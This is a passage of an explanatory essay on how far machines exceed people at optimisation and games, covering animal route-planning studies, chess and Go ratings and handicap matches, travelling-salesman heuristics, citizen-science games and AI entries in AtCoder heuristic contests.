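| Bees, pentagon outdoors | 120 | 27% | 1.7% | Same as shortest |
| Vervets, 2015 layout | 720 | 40% | 1.0% | 16% |
| Vervets, Z layout | 720 | 26% | 0.8% | 55% |

All four groups did far better than chance, but so would any animal that preferred nearby sites. The indoor bees are the clearest evidence against the nearest-site rule. In *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, a simulated insect tested on a similar layout took the nearest-site route on 41 per cent of its successful trials and the shortest route on under 3 per cent, so the real bees must have used a different method.

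### Whether monkeys plan ahead

Gallistel and Cramer argue that vervets look at least three destinations ahead. In Cramer's experiments, captive vervets collected hidden grapes, never remembering more than six locations. The main test used four sites at the corners of a diamond. For example, if each side is 3.25 metres long, the two side corners are 2.5 metres apart, and the start and the far corner are 6 metres apart, the best route depends on whether the monkey will return to the start for another grape. If it won't, it should cross from one side corner to the other and finish at the far corner, which takes 9 metres. Going round the edge and stopping at the last side corner takes 9.75. If the monkey will return, going round the edge takes 13 metres and crossing over takes 15. The best second move therefore depends on what the monkey will do two moves later.

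The monkeys went round the edge in 20 of the 26 trials in which they returned to the start, and crossed over in five of the seven trials in which they did not. This is consistent with the monkeys planning their routes, but the experiment involved only four monkeys. In 2014 the primatologist Charles Janson argued that food at the start did not affect whether the monkeys returned there. He also suggested that the monkeys may have been avoiding the researchers standing nearby.

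Janson then reanalysed the routes of these vervets, Menzel's chimpanzees and a group of yellow-nosed monkeys. According to Howard and Fragaszy, the animals' routes were longer on average than those the nearest-site rule would have produced. Garber and Dolins (2014), in *Primate Spatial Strategies and Cognition*, summarise Janson's alternative as a two-step rule that draws animals towards areas with several rewarding sites. They add that some of the data supported looking three steps ahead. In their own experiment, Howard and Fragaszy had two capuchins steer a laser dot to three pieces of food, and found no planning beyond the next piece. They acknowledge that steering a dot may have been less natural for the monkeys, and therefore harder, than choosing where to go themselves.

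Most of the vervets Teichroeb and Smeltzer studied did not find the shortest path consistently, but one male took it in 55 per cent of trials and one female in 42 per cent. The researchers conclude that these two considered the whole layout, and that others could also plan but did so only when simple rules became inefficient.

The layout suggests a simpler explanation for much of this. From either end of the Z, the nearest platform was 3.9 metres away and the next nearest 4.0, and the monkeys chose between them about equally often. A monkey that mistook the second for the nearest, and then always went to the nearest remaining platform, would take the shortest path, 16.9 metres instead of 21.5. More than half of the shortest paths the monkeys took started at the ends. The male also improved with practice there, which suggests learning. The female's choices from other platforms are better evidence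 of planning, but she made only about 31 trips, 17 of them from one end.

Species may also differ in how they reach good routes. *Mild movement sequence repetition in five primate species* reports that vervets and Japanese macaques started with nearly optimal routes and did not improve, while two lemur species and aye-ayes improved with experience.

### From five sites to twenty

Five sites are a very small problem, with only 120 possible orders. The bees in the pentagon made about 29 trips each, enough to try almost a quarter of them, and the shortest route goes round the edge. In another experiment, vervets took the shortest path in 91 per cent of trials on a pentagon, far more often than on the Z-shaped layout.

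Popular accounts exaggerated the bees' achievement. Meadows (2012), in *Understanding the Flight of the Bumblebee*, a summary that accompanied the radar study, contrasts the bees with computers, which supposedly have to compare every possible route, but computers have had better methods since 1962. The researchers themselves wrote that their model did not imply that bees could match computer algorithms on complex problems.

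Finding short routes among a few sites therefore requires neither language nor deliberate planning, and a machine that only matched people or animals on problems this small would not have achieved much. The bees' method also seems to work poorly on larger problems. In simulations by Reynolds and colleagues, it worked well for up to about ten flowers. With 20, swapping just two flowers in the route would have shortened about 98.5 per cent of the best routes that simulated bees found in 65 trips. The researchers considered computing the shortest routes for comparison impractical, but the Bellman–Held–Karp method needs only about 400 million steps for 20 flowers, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds at most.

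## Ratings of the best people and programs at chess and Go

Chess and Go players measure strength by their results against each other. Nobody can calculate an optimality gap for them, because nobody knows the best move in most positions. Programs overtook the best people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s and have kept improving since, so the two games show how much room there was above the best human play.

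### How Elo ratings work

An Elo rating is a number that predicts results. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average per game,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. With a 700-point lead, the expected score is about 0.98. After each event, players who scored higher than expected gain points, and those who scored lower lose points.

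It is hard to estimate the size of a rating gap from very one-sided results. Around New Year 2017, a version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. A player with a 500-point rating lead would win all 60 about 4 per cent of the time, and one with a 700-point lead about 35 per cent of the time. AlphaGo's lead was therefore probably above 500 points, but it is impossible to tell from these games whether it was 700 or 2,000.

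The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list would not change its predictions. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players who have played each other, directly or through common opponents.

### Current ratings and separate pools

Magnus Carlsen leads the rating list of FIDE, the international chess federation, with 2804 points. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) notes that this is his lowest rating since November 2010. Volunteers at CCRL, a group that tests chess programs against one another, rated the strongest program, Stockfish, at about 3650 in November 2026. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) reproduces the group's lists for chess variants. In one variant, Fischer Random, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. In another, Chess324, the kings and rooks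 stay in place while the other back-row pieces are shuffled separately for each side.

The South Korean Go player Shin Jinseo had a rating of 3863 on the website Go Ratings in May 2024. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, is rated on its own scale, which starts near zero for random play.

| Player | Rating | Pool | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnus Carlsen | 2804 | People, chess | December 2026 |
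| Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura | 2792 | People, chess | December 2026 |
| Stockfish | about 3650 | Programs, chess | November 2026 |
| Stockfish 18 | 3829 | Programs, Chess324 | September 2026 |
| Stockfish 18 | 4093 | Programs, Fischer Random | September 2026 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 4080 | Programs, Fischer Random | September 2026 |
| Shin Jinseo | 3863 | People, Go | May 2024 |
| KataGo's best network | about 14,000 | KataGo versions, Go | 2025 |

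Subtracting Carlsen's rating from Stockfish's gives a lead of about 850, 1,025 or 1,289 points, depending on the list. None of these figures measures the actual gap, because the programs on the CCRL lists play each other and Carlsen plays people. Testers calibrated one well-known engine list against human games in 2000, but programs have since become far too strong for that calibration to be informative.

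Draws also affect rating leads. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder reports that a January 2026 version of Stockfish won 8,937 of 27,000 fast games against other programs, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Its score of 64 per cent is equivalent to a lead of about 100 points over its average opponent. Counting only wins and losses, a method that chess programmers discuss in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, gives a lead of about 327 points.

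### Chess matches with a piece missing

Handicap matches link the ratings of people and programs. If a program starts without a piece and the match is even, the missing piece measures its advantage. Ordinary programs play badly at a handicap because they calculate as if the opponent will reply well, so from a lost position they score nearly every move as equally bad. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, a member of the Leela Chess Zero team suggested a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker. Leela then keeps the position complicated until the opponent makes mistakes. Volunteers have since trained special versions for several handicaps.

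The best test with slow games took place on 29 November 2025, when strong players competed for prize money in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average FIDE rating of 2166, so its score of 71 per cent corresponds to a rating of 2321. By the playing site's measure, everyone who beat Leela played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, and some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

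From these games and earlier ones, the Leela Chess Zero team estimates that Leela would be evenly matched in slow chess with a player rated about 2400 if it starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight. The knight estimate is less certain because the Jerusalem event had only two knight-odds games, both of which Leela won. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reports that in January 2025, before a major upgrade to Leela, the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin led 4–3 at knight odds with one game left, so he at least drew the match.

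If the estimate of 2600 is right, Carlsen would be about 200 points above the break-even level and should score about 0.76 with an extra knight. Leela's advantage over the best person in slow chess would then be worth less than a knight. The advantage is still very large by human standards, since masters normally resign against each other after losing a knight for nothing.

People do much worse in fast games:

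| Handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s a move | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet (even faster) | Drew the match |

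The Nakamura results come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run these versions of Leela. Nakamura, who is 12 points behind Carlsen on the FIDE list, had expected the extra rook to make more of a difference.

In the queen-for-knight games, Leela started without its queen and the person without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games. Titled players played more than 400 games with the extra second per move, and only Xiong finished with a positive score, after losing more games than he won on the first day. Xiong had practised by playing many very fast games against the queen-odds version. A player who prepared for months might do better, so these results probably understate the best that people could achieve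 against such an unusual opponent.

The gap therefore depends heavily on how much time the players have. Playing without one rook, Leela had a performance rating of about 2909 against the grandmasters in blitz and 2321 in Jerusalem. The difference of nearly 600 points comes mostly from people having more time to think in Jerusalem, since Leela moved quickly in both cases.

Another way to handicap a program is to give it less time. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core computer, would be an even match for the world champion with a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion had two hours, the program would have about seven seconds for the whole game. The estimate did not come from a match, but Stockfish has become much stronger since.

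### Grading human moves with a program

A program can also grade people's moves without playing against them. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth used a program to evaluate the possible moves in games by players with known ratings. If the best move would leave a player 0.5 pawns ahead and the move they chose leaves them 0.2 pawns ahead, the error is 0.3 pawns. They fitted a statistical model that relates a player's rating to the size and frequency of these errors, and the model can estimate a rating from the moves alone.

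Extending their fitted line to zero error gives a rating of about 3,570 on the human scale. Carlsen would score about 1 per cent against a player with that rating. But the line extends far beyond any player in the data, and "zero error" meant agreeing with Rybka 3, a 2008 program that current ones beat easily. The figure is therefore better evidence that there is a lot of room above human play than of where the limit is.

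Estimates for individual players vary. ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026), which also rates people from their moves, put Javokhir Sindarov first in November 2026 with 2898, while his Elo rating was 2778. It gave Denis Lazavik 2857, while his Elo rating was 2636. Some of the difference is a selection effect, because players whom the method overrates are more likely to appear near the top. Still, differences of 100 or 200 points are small compared with the gap between people and programs.

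### Handicap stones and the gap in Go

In a Go handicap game, the weaker player places two or more stones on the board before the other side moves. Each stone offsets a difference of about one amateur grade. The gap between a new professional and a top one was traditionally worth only two or three stones. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, after giving him two stones.

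In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind rated their program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, roughly 1,500 points above the best people at the time. To connect their scale to people, they included earlier versions' matches against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. They explained that ratings based only on games between AlphaGo versions would have been unrealistically high, because a new version can learn to beat its predecessors without improving as much against everyone else. KataGo's rating of 14,000 has the same problem. The 1,500-point gap is also rough, because it rests on two five-game matches against people and a chain of games between programs.

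Strong Go programs also have weaknesses that opponents can exploit. In 2023 an amateur beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games using a strategy that another program had discovered, and in 2024 newly trained attacking programs still beat every defence that researchers tested. A program can therefore be far stronger than any person in normal play and still lose to a person who knows its weakness, so its average result against ordinary opponents and its result against a prepared opponent are different measures of headroom.

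### How far programs are from perfect play

Top chess programs usually draw with each other, which might mean they play almost perfectly. *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025) covers 243,600 fast games, of which 64.5 per cent were draws. White won 29.4 per cent and Black 6.0 per cent, which suggests many games started from openings that favoured White. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, from early 2026, the programs ranked fifth to tenth drew 61 to 67 per cent of their games. Draws are even more common from the normal starting position. In top-level correspondence chess, where people may consult programs for days, nearly every game is a draw.

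If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, a perfect player's lead on the rating scale is limited. Suppose a program draws 98 per cent of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. Its average score is 0.49 per game, which puts it only 7 rating points behind. If the games started from difficult openings, the same program might lose much more often and be hundreds of points behind.

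Two players of similar strength can draw often because neither can exploit the other's mistakes. In the 1927 world championship match, José Raúl Capablanca and Alexander Alekhine drew 25 of their 34 games, or 74 per cent, a higher share than on the programs' list, though both were a long way from perfect. Capablanca mistakenly feared that masters would soon draw nearly every game, and he proposed a larger board with extra pieces.

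New versions of Stockfish also keep beating old ones. The developers announced gains of up to 46 points each for Stockfish 17 and 18, and up to 44 for Stockfish 19, which came out in September 2026. A lead of 44 points means an expected score of only 0.56, but version 19 won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 18. According to Chessdom, Stockfish 13 seemed unbeatable in 2021. Four years later it was in 17th place, close to 200 points behind the latest version at the time. Stockfish 13 must have been making mistakes that no opponent in 2021 could punish.

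Solved endgames allow a direct check of a program's play. Computers have tabulated the correct result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, which is about 4 × 10¹⁴ positions. In one of them, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller, 2021) compared Leela's choices with these tables in endgames of up to five pieces. Leela made fewer mistakes with stronger networks and longer searches, but still made some. A full game starts with 32 pieces, too many for anyone to check a program's play this way.

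Go is even harder to check, because computers have solved it only on very small boards, such as 5 × 5. Nobody has measured how many handicap stones a perfect player could give the best program, and existing estimates are guesses. White normally receives about seven points for moving second, which suggests that one move at the start is worth about 14 points. If the best program lost about 14 points to mistakes over a whole game, it would be about one stone from perfect. Go has no draws when White's compensation includes a half-point, so even a very small improvement can still win games. This is one reason ratings can rise much further in Go than in chess.

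### What the games can show about hard problems

Chess and Go, generalised to boards of any size, are NP-hard but probably harder than any problem in NP. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, and John Michael Robson proved the same for Go under one common set of rules in 1983. Deciding who wins from a given position is therefore at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, which includes every problem in NP. Neither generalised game is known to be in NP. The length of a travelling salesman's tour can be checked by adding up its distances, but a proof that White can force a win may have to cover every possible reply by Black.

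No polynomial-time method can solve these generalised games, even if P = NP, yet the best chess and Go programs are much stronger than the best people. This is a counterexample to the general argument that hardness leaves little room above people because machines face the same limit on exact solutions. However, the theorems concern boards that grow without limit, while real games use 64 squares or 361 points, and the games don't show how much room there is in any particular routing or packing problem.

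Contests also magnify small differences between players. Suppose each player makes 40 moves, and on each move the weaker player has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a losing mistake and the stronger a 99.9 per cent chance. If a game is drawn when both players or neither make such a mistake, the stronger player wins about 32 per cent of games and loses under 3 per cent, or about 12 wins for every loss. By contrast, a delivery company whose routes are 1 per cent longer than a competitor's is only 1 per cent worse off on distance. A large Elo gap therefore doesn't imply a large optimality gap.

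Still, people misjudged how much room was left. Before AlphaGo, Go professionals often guessed that they would need only three or four handicap stones against a perfect player. Within two years of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, the best human needed at least two against a program. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by only 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Most of the present gap between programs and people opened after that match, so matching the best person did not mean that a program was near the limit.

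The room for superhuman performance may be much smaller in a simpler game such as checkers. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost fewer than ten games in a career of about 45 years. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play. A perfect program could therefore have gained very little against Tinsley.

### What people have learned from programs

If people can learn from stronger programs, their earlier performance was not the best that human brains could achieve. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a program preferred. The quality of the players' moves changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also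 departed from familiar sequences more often, and their new moves tended to be better than new moves had been before AlphaGo's win.

Programs probably caused the improvement, given the timing, but part of it may be memory. A player can memorise the openings a program plays most often and score well on the early moves without understanding them. The measure also depends on agreement with a program, although that is a reasonable standard when the program is so much stronger.

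Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn ideas from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero and apply them to new positions. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that it used in choosing moves but were rare in human games. Four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better on the new puzzles. The study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing the answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from AlphaZero's ideas.

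Elo ratings do not show conclusively whether the best chess players have improved. The highest human rating fell from 2882 in May 2014, when Carlsen set the record, to 2804 in December 2026. But if all leading players learn from the same programs, their play can improve while the differences between them shrink, which lowers the top rating.

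## Head-to-head comparisons of people and programs on optimisation problems

Unlike for most chess positions, researchers can compute the best possible answer for many maps of cities, which is the shortest tour, and measure how much longer people's and programs' tours are. People and programs can also compete at inventing heuristics, which means writing a program that does well on many instances. Computers overtook people at finding short tours decades ago, but the best people were still ahead at inventing heuristics in July 2025.

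### Repairing a tour by exchanging links

Some tour programs build a route in one pass, and others start from such a route and improve it. The six cities in the rubber-band example are at A (0, 0), B (8, 0), C (8, 7), D (0, 7), E (4, 3) and F (5, 4), with coordinates in kilometres. A one-pass program that starts at A and always goes to the nearest unvisited city produces the tour A–E–F–C–B–D–A, which is 35.29 km long. The shortest tour is 33.31 km.

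The 2-opt heuristic removes two links and reconnects the two pieces the other way round:

| | Links | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | F–C and B–D | 4.24 + 10.63 = 14.87 km |
| Added | F–B and C–D | 5.00 + 8.00 = 13.00 km |

This saves 1.87 km and gives the tour A–E–F–B–C–D–A, at 33.41 km. The two removed links do not cross, so a person looking only for crossings would have missed this pair. The new tour has nine pairs of links that do not share a city. Exchanging any of these pairs makes the tour longer, so 2-opt stops there, with a tour 0.3 per cent longer than the shortest one.

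A heuristic called 3-opt can replace three links at once. Replacing A–E, F–B and C–D (18 km) with A–B, C–F and E–D (17.90 km) gives the shortest tour. Here 2-opt could also have found this tour by removing A–E and B–D from the first tour instead, so its result depends on which exchange it tries first.

Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published a more flexible method in 1973. The Lin–Kernighan heuristic exchanges one link after another for as long as the exchanges so far add up to a saving, so the number of links is not fixed in advance. It then keeps the best complete tour it found along the way.

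### Named heuristics and people on one scale

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch tested many tour programs on random maps of 100 to a million cities. They measured each tour against a calculated lower limit about 0.7 per cent below the length of the shortest tour. The table shows their averages, rounded and adjusted to be relative to the shortest tour. The times are for a 1993 workstation.

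| Method | Gap, 100 cities | Gap, 10,000 cities | Time, 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unvisited city | 25% | 23% | 0.3 s |
| Greedy | 19% | 16% | 1.1 s |
| Christofides | 9% | 9% | 42 s |
| 2-opt | 4% | 4% | 3.8 s |
| 3-opt | 2% | 2% | 4.7 s |
| Lin–Kernighan | 1% | 1% | 9.8 s |
| Average person | about 11% | not tested | not tested |

The greedy program starts with the shortest link on the map, then keeps adding the next shortest link that doesn't give a city a third link or close the loop before it includes every city. Christofides's method has the best worst-case guarantee of the six, but the three repair methods do better in practice.

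The average person, at about 11 per cent, falls between the greedy and Christofides algorithms. The best of the 101 people Yi and colleagues studied averaged 2.4 per cent on maps of 30, 60 and 90 cities, slightly worse than 3-opt. Specialists had carefully tuned these programs, whereas most of the volunteers had no training. The difference in speed is much larger. People took about three minutes to draw a tour of 100 cities, while 3-opt took 0.04 seconds on the 1993 machine.

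Faster hardware has since widened that lead. The same Lin–Kernighan program that took 9.8 seconds for 10,000 cities in 1993 took 0.57 seconds on a computer from 2008. DIMACS's *Results Page* explains that, because of such changes, organisers converted all running times in a later open comparison of tour programs to a common scale.

Programs that use simple heuristics also do worse without a map. When Johnson and McGeoch replaced the map with a table of random distances, the gap of 3-opt rose to about 10 per cent for 100 cities and 63 per cent for 10,000. The gap of 2-opt rose to 34 and 125 per cent. People's tours of ten cities with random travel times were about 45 per cent too long. Both people and simple heuristics therefore lose much of their accuracy when nearby cities no longer have short links to the same neighbours. This supports the shared-limit view to some extent, although a computer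 can still solve a ten-city table exactly.

### Solvers in current use

Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University published an improved version of Lin–Kernighan, called LKH, in 2000. Its basic step exchanges up to five links, and it considers only a few promising neighbours for each city. LKH found the tour of 81,998 South Korean bars that another program then proved shortest. It also produced the near-optimal tour of 1,904,711 cities.

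Neural networks that learn to find tours are faster than LKH on small maps but slightly less accurate. In a 2020 test, a network called POMO found tours of 10,000 random maps of 100 cities in about a minute. Its tours were on average 0.14 per cent longer than the shortest possible. LKH took about 25 minutes, and its tours were practically optimal. The times are not strictly comparable, because the network ran on a graphics processor and had already trained for a long time on maps of the same size.

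Zhou and colleagues reported that their program DualOpt found tours of 100,000 cities up to 1.4 per cent shorter than LKH's, and did so 104 times as fast. LKH's tours in that test must therefore have been at least 1.4 per cent longer than the shortest possible. LKH does far better than that when it has enough time, so the result shows only that learned methods help when time is short.

### The claim that people beat the best algorithms

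Around 2000, psychologists sometimes said that people outperform computers on the TSP. MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle wrote in *Modelling human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (1999) that people's tours in the 1996 experiments were significantly shorter than those of "the best known algorithms".

The 1996 experiments compared people with three algorithms, which *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems* (Holzinger, Plass and colleagues, 2017) lists as nearest neighbour, largest interior angle and convex hull. All three build a tour once and never revise it. The stronger Lin–Kernighan heuristic was already 23 years old, and the maps had only 10 or 20 cities, few enough for the Bellman–Held–Karp method to solve exactly. The convex-hull algorithm beat the average person on both sizes of map. The claim that people beat programs is therefore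 true only of the best human tours, and only against weak programs that had one attempt each.

The 1999 paper contains a counterexample. On a well-known problem with 10 cities, the best human tours were 2.7 and 3.0 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour, while the psychologists' hull-based model found that shortest tour.

Holzinger and colleagues hoped that people could at least help programs. They let a person intervene in an ant colony program, in which simulated ants mark the links of short tours so that later ants are more likely to follow them. Expertise cannot change whether a problem is NP-hard, although they suggest that a doctor's expertise can help with problems that would otherwise "remain NP-hard". They acknowledge that there was little quantitative evidence that such help works. A person and a program together would have to beat LKH to show that the person adds anything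 on the TSP, and LKH leaves almost nothing to improve on small maps.

### Games in which players competed with programs

Other researchers built games in the hope that players would outdo programs at scientific problems. In Foldit, which the University of Washington released in 2008, players try to fold a protein into the shape with the lowest energy. Simplified versions of this problem are NP-hard. Players pull and twist the protein chain on the screen and can run automatic tools from Rosetta, a folding program developed at the same university.

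In 2010 the Foldit team compared players with Rosetta on ten proteins whose shapes were not yet public. The players did better on five, about equally well on three and worse on two. In 2011 the team reported that players had produced a usable model of an enzyme from a monkey virus in three weeks, after specialists had failed for more than a decade. The human results were the best from tens of thousands of players, who had Rosetta's tools and their own judgement. The comparison was therefore between Rosetta alone and Rosetta with a large crowd, and it does not show how a typical person would perform.

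The players' advantage at predicting protein shapes lasted about a decade. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in the field's main competition about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them.

The success of Quantum Moves, a game from Aarhus University, was shorter-lived. Players dragged a beam of light across the screen to move an atom quickly without disturbing it. This is a difficult optimisation problem, though not one of the classic NP-hard ones. In 2016 the Aarhus team reported in *Nature* that players succeeded where purely numerical methods failed. Two years later the physicist Dries Sels showed that a simple program beat every player by starting from a random movement, making small changes and keeping those that improved it. The Aarhus team then found an error in the code for its own numerical method and retracted the paper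 in 2020.

A second version of the game let players run an optimiser on their own attempts. In 2021 the team reported that players' results were roughly as good as those from the best standard methods run on a computer cluster. That is respectable for amateurs with home computers, but much of it was due to the optimiser.

### Language models that draw the tour themselves

A language model can look for a short tour itself, without running a tour program. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team gave GPT-4 the coordinates of the cities as text, together with some earlier tours and their lengths, and repeatedly asked for shorter ones. GPT-4 found the shortest tour on all five maps of 10 cities. Its best tours were on average 1.4 per cent longer than the shortest possible for 20 cities and 11 per cent longer for 50.

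GPT-4 was told the length of every tour it tried, so the closest human comparison is the Chilean championship, whose selected players also had feedback and ended with an average gap of 1.2 per cent. In 2024 Mohammed Elhenawy and colleagues gave models only a picture of the points, as psychologists do with volunteers, and the models produced workable tours of small maps.

These models are now old. A current model that can run code doesn't need to draw a tour this way, because it can write a version of 2-opt or call LKH. A test that forbids code may measure visual reasoning well, but it underestimates how good the model's tours could be.

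### Contests in writing heuristics

People can solve a single instance, for example by drawing a tour, or invent a method such as 2-opt that helps to solve every instance. Foldit's players did some of both. They wrote and shared short programs called recipes, and by 2011 one of the most popular recipes closely resembled an algorithm that the laboratory had developed independently and not yet published.

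AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs contests in this skill. In its heuristic contests, everyone writes a program for the same new optimisation problem. AtCoder then runs each program on many hidden instances, usually with 2 to 10 seconds for each. In one contest, the program had to choose a set number of deliveries from a long list and plan a short route that made every pickup before its drop-off. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a contest typically attracts about 1,000 people and lasts either about four hours or one to two weeks.

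AI systems have taken part live, and their results improved quickly:

| Contest | AI system | Time | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHC047, May 2025 | ALE-Agent | 4 hours | 21st among more than 1,000 people |
| World finals, July 2025 | OpenAI | 10 hours | 2nd, with 12 human finalists |
| AHC058, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 4 hours | 1st, ahead of 804 people |
| World finals, 2026 | OpenAI | 2 days | 1st |

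#### The 2025 world finals

The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho) won the 2025 final. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives his score as 1,812,272,558,909 points and that of OpenAI's model as 1,654,675,725,406, a margin of about 9.5 per cent. Nobody knows the highest possible score, so the margin does not show how far either score was from the optimum.

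The human finalists were among the best in the world at this kind of contest. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the model worked without help for ten hours under the same rules as the people. OpenAI sponsored the contest and did not reveal which model it used, so outsiders could not judge how much computing the model needed to finish second. Fatigue handicapped the people, and Psyho was "completely exhausted" at the end.

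#### ALE-Bench and Sakana's agent

Imajuku and colleagues, half of them at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and half at AtCoder, turned 40 past AtCoder contests into a benchmark. They rated each result on AtCoder's performance scale, which resembles Elo and usually runs from 0 to 3500. In the simplest test, models wrote a program without the long cycle of testing and revision that people go through. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average of the 12 main models:

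| | o3 | Average contestant |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 1044 | 1260 |
| Contests at 1600 or above | 5% | 24% |
| Contests at 2000 or above | 0% | 8.5% |
| AtCoder rating | 1456 | 1414 |

The typical contestant had a better average performance than o3 but a slightly lower rating. AtCoder designed the rating to encourage people to take risks, so a few very good results can raise it a lot. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend judging AI systems by average performance. People had hours or weeks, much longer than the models, but the contests were already over, so the models may have seen discussions of the solutions during training.

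Live contests avoid that second problem. Sakana AI's ALE-Agent gives language models advice on standard techniques such as simulated annealing, has them write many programs, and develops the most promising ones further. The company's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent placed 21st in one such contest in May 2025.

The agent first won on 14 December 2025. The problem was to plan 500 steps of production in which some machines make apples and others make more machines. According to Sakana AI, the agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro in four hours, about 20 a minute, for about $1,300 in total. No person can try ideas at that rate. The agent had the same rules and deadline as everyone else, but it had more resources.

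The winning program built a plan with a greedy rule and then improved it by simulated annealing, both human inventions. It also added ideas of its own, giving machines that were not yet running a "virtual power" so that the greedy rule would count them in advance, and rebuilding large parts of a plan at once to escape from poor plans. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had not anticipated this form of annealing, but he thought people were still better at the reasoning behind the greedy part. The runner-up, a person, also used large rebuilding steps.

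Over all its contests, the agent had a rating of 2592, which would have placed it 66th among active users, so one win does not show that it was the strongest competitor.

#### The 2026 world finals

The next world finals had a much clearer result. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system won by a wide margin over two days, even though the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem that they expected to favour people. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

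The human contestants were again experts. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) lists one finalist, eijirou, with a rating of 3281, almost 700 points above ALE-Agent's in December. They also had a reason to try hard, since AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who won the contest and beat the AI. The rules barred submissions between 22:00 and 08:00 but allowed work to continue, so an AI system could have gained several hours while people slept.

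OpenAI also won the other division, where contestants look for efficient exact methods instead of heuristics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best person scored 4,300. The system had no internet access. It solved three problems quickly but needed about three hours for the fourth and longer for the fifth. These problems have efficient solutions, so the result provides little direct evidence about NP-hard problems, but it shows that the system could find fast methods that none of the 12 human finalists found in the seven hours available.

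Other evidence suggests that this also happens outside contests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models usually match or beat the people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Those people were skilled but not world champions.

### Heuristics that programs have invented

In a contest, the AI system has a few hours or days to write a program for a problem it has just seen. Researchers have also let such systems work on well-known problems for much longer. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in December 2023, was an early success. In FunSearch, a language model writes many versions of a short function, a separate program scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as examples for the next round.

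One test was online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible overall. A standard human rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. Suppose each bin holds 10 kg, two bins have 4 kg and 7 kg of space left, and a 3 kg item arrives. Best fit puts it in the first bin, leaving 1 kg of space that few later items can use. FunSearch's heuristic uses the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight. Otherwise it usually puts the item where it leaves a larger, more useful space, which here is the second bin, with 4 kg left.

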